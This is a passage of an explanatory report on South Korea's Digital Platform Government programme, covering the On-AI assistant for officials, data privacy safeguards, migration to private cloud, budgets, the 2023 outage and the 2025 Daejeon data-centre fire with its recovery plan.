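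Adoption is also a poor measure of use. Edaily's *‘공무원 AI’ 확산 속도 내지만…주무부처 접속률 40%* (2026) reported that an average of about 40% of staff at the interior ministry itself logged in each week, citing figures that the opposition lawmaker Kim Seon-min obtained.

Even that figure is hard to interpret, because a login doesn't show how long people used On-AI or whether it saved them work. But the ministry promotes the platform, so its staff should include some of the keenest users.

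The idea of an assistant that drafts documents using private companies' technology goes back to the 2023 plan. It is unclear whether any model, data or contract carried over from DPG to On-AI. The Lee government was responsible for the rollout across ministries.

Other parts of the Lee government's programme are newer. *AI 민주정부, 청사진을 넘어 현장으로* (최, 2026) describes 30 core AI tasks across government, 12 starter projects and a support centre for public-sector AI that opened in April 2026. In August the interior ministry told the cabinet that it would offer round-the-clock AI advice on civil petitions and open a platform where citizens could propose and debate policies (최, 2026, *국민주권, AI로 구현… 'AI민주정부' 실현 본격화*). The DPG Committee had already promised AI advice on petitions and more public participation. But the ministry now plans much more than an assistant for officials. It wants to redesign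 their work, public data, law and information systems around AI (강, 2026, *“행정 전면 AI로 재설계”…'AI 민주정부' 속도*).

### Privacy and security

Linking data across ministries increases the harm that a breach or misuse can do. A stolen password that once opened one ministry's records might open several, and an official snooping on a neighbour could learn much more. When Asia Economy asked about the concentration, misuse and leakage of personal data, Koh called security and privacy the most important preconditions for DPG and listed several safeguards.

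To deal with misuse by insiders, the committee wanted to require public systems to record who opened personal data and to analyse those records. Such logs can deter misuse only if someone reads them. None of the 13 institutions in the OECD's survey reported using data to ensure accountability through audit trails. The question was about monitoring government work in general, so the result doesn't prove that they ignore access logs, but it is not encouraging.

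MyData gives people a say in where their records go. The interior ministry's version dates from 2019, and a 2023 amendment to the privacy law provided a basis for extending the scheme across sectors. The Presidential Committee on DPG promised a MyData Hub for public services, finance and communications by 2026, but no known source confirms that it opened. Consent protects people less when they need a benefit and would otherwise have to spend a morning collecting certificates.

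Personal data safety zones would let researchers and companies analyse pseudonymised data in a controlled environment. The controls matter because someone could identify people by combining pseudonymised records with other information. The committee also planned to use homomorphic encryption, which allows calculations on data while it stays encrypted.

Zero trust keeps checking users after they log in, so a stolen account for one service should not give an intruder access to others. Supply-chain checks require agencies to list the chips, servers, network equipment and software libraries in their systems and to name the suppliers. If someone discovers a flaw in a library, the agencies can find every system that uses it. Neither measure stops an official with valid access from misusing it, so the logs are still necessary.

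The committee had promised "100% security" by 2026. In February of that year, the National AI Strategy Committee's action plan described recent hacking as serious and said attackers had broken into certified companies and even the government's administrative network. The plan does not attribute the attacks to data sharing. Its remedies include a pilot, due by the end of 2026, that would let ethical hackers legally search public and private systems for weaknesses.

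The programme also depends on consent, but only 43% of Koreans thought a public agency would use their personal data just for legitimate purposes, according to the OECD. Its reviewers criticised the lack of a comprehensive public register of the AI systems and algorithms that government uses. Chile, the United Kingdom and the Netherlands have moved towards one. Korea has a collection of use cases, but agencies don't have to report their systems to it or keep the entries current. The reviewers recommended publishing each system's datasets, decision-making logic and safeguards. Without that information, people may never learn that an algorithm assessed them and wrongly passed them over for a benefit.

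## Private cloud, private companies and the budget

The DPG Committee wanted private companies to supply more of the computers needed to run the single portal, the DPG Hub and the officials' AI, and much of the software too. In 2023 many central government systems ran in data centres belonging to the National Information Resources Service (NIRS), an agency of the interior ministry.

### State data centres, private cloud or both

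In the plan, "private cloud" means a cloud that a private company runs and rents out. The company shares its machines and engineers among many customers, so a tax agency could rent extra capacity just for the filing season. A government with its own data centre has to buy enough machines for the busiest day and find engineers who will accept civil service pay, but it controls the building and staff and isn't exposed to a supplier's rent increases.

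Agencies can also combine the two, for example by running a system in a state data centre and keeping a standby copy in a private cloud. At NIRS's centre in Daegu, companies provide cloud services from inside a state building.

Agencies also have to decide how much of an old system to keep. Suppose one large program handles the logins, searches, payments and printing for a certificate service. An agency can replace ageing hardware fairly quickly by copying the program unchanged onto rented machines. But a fault in the payment code can still stop the whole service, and the agency has to run another copy of the whole program to cope with a rush of logins.

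In a cloud-native version, each of these jobs is a separate small program. The cloud can add copies of just the login program, or restart a failed payment program on another machine while people keep searching. But developers have to rewrite the old system and then maintain many connected parts, which is probably not worth the trouble for an internal notice board.

In October 2023 the committee made private cloud and cloud-native design the default for any system an agency built or upgraded, "barring extenuating circumstances" (Ji-Eun Jeong, 2023, *S.Korean public sector's ICT systems to fully convert to cloud*). Agencies were to prioritize ready-made private SaaS. The interior ministry would lead the conversion through 2025, and individual agencies would then carry out most of it.

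### What the 70% target counts

The target was to make 70% of "relevant systems" cloud-native by 2026, so an old system copied onto rented machines should not count. The Presidential Committee on DPG did not define "relevant" in its slides. If it meant all 17,090 public systems of 2022, the target was nearly 12,000 systems. In September 2023 the committee also promised to make all 13,276 public-sector "information resources" cloud-native by 2030, according to Asia Business Daily's *Yoon Government Shows Commitment to Digital Transformation*. If the 70% applied to those, the target was about 9,300. "Relevant" could also have meant only systems due for an upgrade, a much smaller group.

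In March 2026 the government put the public sector's cloud transition rate at 42.4%, according to MLex's *South Korea approves plan to migrate public-sector information systems to cloud* (2026). That rate includes systems that were moved without being rebuilt, so the cloud-native share is probably lower. The government has therefore almost certainly missed the target on any broad reading of "relevant".

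The deadline for just moving systems to the cloud has slipped too. In its 2021 to 2025 digital plan, the government promised to move every public system by 2025, according to the OECD. On an official web page, dgovkorea's *Acceleration of the government's digital transformation with cloud computing*, it promises to move more than 10,000 systems by 2026. In March 2026 ministers set a 2030 deadline for moving all systems, with cloud-native technology for key ones, according to Digital Today. That October the government was still preparing the detailed roadmap, which was due by the end of the year, as 한 (2026), in *[AI 고속도로] 정부 정보시스템 2030년까지 클라우드 전환…12월 로드맵 나온다*, reported.

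### Which companies can supply the cloud

A cloud company needs a certificate from the Cloud Security Assurance Program (CSAP) to host public systems. The OECD notes that the government uses certified domestic companies, which has helped the local industry, and that caution about North Korean attacks has slowed the adoption of some cloud services. Agencies therefore have few suppliers to choose from. The interior ministry invited six domestic suppliers to an event in October 2026 for agencies to compare services, costs and technical support, according to *공공기관 민간 클라우드 이전 확대…정부-CSP 6개사 한자리에* (한, 2026).

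The list may grow. 한 (2026) reported in *공공 클라우드 외산 문턱 낮아지나* that in September 2026 the National Intelligence Service was planning to let suppliers keep a public cloud's control plane abroad. The control plane is the software that starts, stops and configures customers' machines. Korean suppliers said they did not oppose foreign competition itself, but thought it unfair to relax rules they had already met. More competition could lower prices, but whoever operates a control plane can shut down a service even if all its data stays in Korea.

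### What companies would sell and build

The committee also wanted companies to supply the AI for public services, and in 2023 it planned 100 such services. Asia Business Daily's *Naver Cloud Selected Consecutively for 'Super Large AI' Project* reports that in 2024 Naver Cloud, part of the company that runs Korea's leading search engine, joined three of the eight projects in a state programme. One of the three was to analyse building plans for Seoul's fire service. In a separate programme, 36 institutions chose Naver as their supplier. These figures come from the company, and they do not show whether the services helped anyone.

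The case for offering public services in private apps is that people already use those apps every day. With a standard API, a navigation app can show available slots for a vehicle inspection and book one, so drivers don't have to find the government's site. According to the interior ministry's work plan for 2024, the government opened six services this way in 2023, including train tickets and vehicle inspections, and the government planned 21 more for 2024, such as passport reissue and vaccination records. Even if all 21 opened, the total would have been 27, about an eighth of the 220 due by 2026. No later total is known.

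The target of 10,000 firms is harder to check because the committee described them both as SaaS businesses and as GovTech companies, which are different groups. A firm that sells booking software to restaurants counts only as SaaS, and one that installs flood sensors for cities counts only as GovTech. No official count of either group is known.

Companies would also build on opened public data, as Korean developers had done before the plan. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, a state health insurance agency released data on pharmacies' mask stocks through APIs, and developers built apps that showed people where to find masks. Sellers had to log every sale, which kept the stock figures current. The OECD reports that waiting times fell after technical problems at the start.

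Digital twins need equally current data. To prepare for floods, a city could combine a model of its streets and drains with live readings from rain gauges, then simulate a storm to see which underpass fills first. An error in the drain map may lead the city to close the wrong underpass. The government proposed a pilot zone for problems such as floods and heatwaves in 2024, and Incheon has been developing a twin of the whole city to test planning decisions. There is no known confirmation that the government completed the twins the committee had scheduled for 2025.

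An agency can also become too dependent on a supplier. If its developers rely on one cloud's own database and AI tools, they have to rewrite the system to leave, which gives the supplier a stronger bargaining position when the contract comes up for renewal. The government promises lower running costs, but a system with steady traffic gains little from flexible capacity, and renting for years may cost more than buying the machines.

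Korea's budget rules make this harder. Ministries receive money for digital projects one year at a time, while a cloud bill rises and falls with use. Public institutions told the OECD's reviewers that the allocations were too rigid for them to change course during a project. In the OECD's 2023 index, Korea scored 83% for managing digital investments, against an average of 51%. But it scored zero on whether its standard project model includes agile methods, in which a team builds and tests a small part at a time.

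The reviewers suggested multi-year funding, design contests and partnerships in which agencies and companies develop a solution together. These would suit GovTech start-ups better than tenders for fully specified systems, because such tenders favour firms that have built similar systems before.

### Proposed, approved and spent

The programme had no single budget. The committee added up projects from the ministries' own budgets, as Cha explains for 2023 in *400 Billion Invested to Accelerate Yoon's Pledge for a 'Digital Platform Government'*. Asia Business Daily's *Apply for Civil Complaints Without Documents* (2024) gives the approved figure for 2024.

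| Budget year | Government's proposal | Approved by the National Assembly | Spent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 405 billion won | About 420 billion won, implied by the 2024 figures | Not known |
| 2024 | 926.2 billion won | 938.6 billion won | Not known |
| 2025 and 2026 | No programme total known | No programme total known | Not known |

The proposed 2024 budget was 507 billion won, or 121%, higher than the 2023 budget, which implies a 2023 budget of about 419 billion. The approved 2024 budget was 517.9 billion, or 123%, higher, which implies about 421 billion. Both estimates are slightly above the 405 billion proposed for 2023, so either the National Assembly added money or the committee later counted more projects.

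Some of the money went to programmes that already existed. The 2024 proposal included 14.1 billion won to expand MyData and 20.5 billion won for mobile identity cards, and both programmes were in the government's 2021 to 2025 digital plan. It is unclear how much existing work was relabelled in this way, because the projects that Asia Business Daily lists add up to 153 billion won, about a sixth of the proposal. The doubling of the budget is therefore weak evidence of how much new work the plan started.

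Cloud conversion was the largest listed item, at 75.8 billion won, or about 8% of the proposal. Spending that amount each year from 2024 to 2030 would provide about 40 million won for each of the 13,276 information resources. After the 2025 fire, the government set aside 19.6 billion won to move 15 systems to the cloud at the Daegu centre, or about 1.3 billion won each. The comparison is rough because those were emergency moves and the sum included rent, but it suggests that 75.8 billion won a year would have fallen far short of the cost of full conversion.

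The spending figures are missing, and Korea generally publishes little about the progress of its digital projects. It scored 20% in the OECD's index for publishing such information, about half the average. France and Denmark publish the costs and delays of their major projects, and the reviewers recommended that Korea do something similar.

### The outage of November 2023

Seven months after the plan's launch, the Gov24 portal failed and disrupted public services across the country. A few days later, on 23 November, the state procurement site went down for about an hour. According to Asia Business Daily's *[Report] Some Regrets Due to System Failure... but the 'Digital Government' Continues* (2023), this happened on the opening day of a Busan exhibition where the committee and the interior ministry were showcasing digital government. Koh Jean called the failures painful, but also proof that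 the government needed long-term reform.

The interior ministry's work plan does not name a technical cause, but its remedies suggest the ministry feared that a fault in one place could spread through shared networks and logins. It wanted to separate the systems' networks and offer other ways to log in if the authentication system failed. It also planned to let large companies bid for public IT projects and to sign maintenance contracts lasting at least two or three years. The same risk applied to DPG, where a fault in the single portal or login could affect every user.

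The ministry also promised to duplicate all the equipment behind its most important systems, up from 41%, so that a second machine could take over if one broke. But a second machine in the same building would not help if the whole building shut down.

### The fire in Daejeon

On the evening of 26 September 2025, workers at NIRS's Daejeon centre were moving lithium-ion batteries out of a fifth-floor server room when a battery sparked and caught fire. The fire gutted the room. Staff shut down all 709 systems in the building early the next morning, and the fire was fully out by that evening.

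The workers were moving the batteries to make the building safer. The centre had a separate battery room in the basement when it opened in 2005, but put batteries in the server rooms after introducing a government cloud in 2012. A 2022 fire at a data centre run by the private company SK C&C alerted NIRS to the danger, and it began separating batteries from servers in 2024, according to the National AI Strategy Committee's report on the NIRS fire.

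NIRS had backups of data, but many systems lacked disaster recovery, meaning a second site with equipment ready to take over. No NIRS system ran at two sites at the same time. For many systems, staff had to restore backup data by hand and wait for new machines. Repairs in Daejeon brought back 693 systems by 14 November. The other 16 moved to Daegu, and the last of them returned to service on 30 December, 95 days after the fire.

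In March 2024, at least one agency asked NIRS to provide disaster recovery for a top-grade system. NIRS refused the next month because the government had not yet settled its policy. NIRS ran the machines and each ministry ran its own software, so responsibility was split. NIRS had about 300 civil servants and relied on roughly 1,000 contract workers.

### The recovery plan of February 2026

The National AI Strategy Committee proposed closing the Daejeon centre by 2030 and sorting public systems by how much harm a stoppage would do.

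| Class | Example | Time to recover | Method | Due |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | Resident register | Up to 1 hour | Two sites run the system at once | 2028 |
| A2 | Bokjiro, the welfare site | 3 to 12 hours | A standby system waits at another site | 2029 |
| A3 | Onnara, the officials' document system | 1 to 5 days | Another site keeps a current copy of the data | 2030 |
| A4 | Agency home pages | No target | Backups stored elsewhere | 2030 |

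The committee planned to build recovery systems for 134 NIRS systems in 2026 at a cost of 306 billion won. Agencies with such systems would have to hold a realistic drill at least once a year.

The interior ministry objected that the proposed times suited private clouds but not older systems, which might need new equipment and connections after a disaster. A week later, one of the experts said that 12 hours and five days were far too long for a cloud, and that old-style servers would miss even those limits because government purchasing is so slow.

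A second classification, by secrecy, would determine where each system runs. Classified data would stay in government data centres, while sensitive and open data would move to private clouds with CSAP certificates. Executives from Naver Cloud, KT Cloud, NHN Cloud and Samsung SDS sat on the task force behind these proposals, and their companies stand to gain from them.

Progress has been slow. By June 2026 the interior ministry had surveyed the grades of more than 10,000 systems but had yet to confirm them (최 (2026), *[ET시선] 공공시스템 대전환, 도전 기반이 성패 가른다*). Recovery within an hour was still a goal a year after the fire (최 (2026), *공공정보시스템 1시간내 복구...국정자원 대전센터 폐쇄*). About 50 of Daejeon's roughly 690 systems were due to move to private clouds in 2026, and up to 250 more in 2027 (최 (2026), *공공시스템 민간 이전, 클라우드 큰장 열린다*).

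### Does the fire support private cloud?

The fire is strong evidence against keeping important systems in one building, but weaker evidence for private cloud, because SK C&C's private data centre burned too. After that fire, the government tightened the safety rules for private data centres, and its own centres fell behind. In June 2025, 69.5% of the sites running the public sector's most important systems still had no separate battery room. Private centres may therefore be safer now, but more because of stricter rules than because they are private.

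An agency that copied its system unchanged into a single private data centre would still be exposed to a fire there. The agency needs a second site, and a large cloud company can provide one more easily than the agency can build it. Cloud-native design also helps, because it divides a system into small programs that are easier to restart elsewhere. But NIRS could have run its top systems at two of its own centres, and under the 2026 plan it is to do so for ten of those systems.

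### A government team for public AI services

The February 2026 plan also called for a new unit to oversee the government's computer systems. *'공공AI 신속개발' 민간중심 정부조직 만든다* (박, 2026) reported that by June the government had turned to a different idea, a task force of up to 100 private-sector experts who would plan and build public AI services themselves. The model is Britain's Government Digital Service, which employs hundreds of developers. AI changes quickly, but under Korea's current rules an agency can spend two or three years on feasibility studies and planning before it invites bids.

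The team would take on AI services and projects whose tasks or budgets need to change quickly, and leave the rest to the usual tenders. It would start inside the science ministry, because a body serving the whole government would need a change in the law. In-house developers could reduce dependence on suppliers, since they would know enough to judge a company's work and to replace it. But the team would also take over supervising public systems, and 100 people may be too few to oversee some 16,000 systems while building new ones. No known report confirms that the team has started work.
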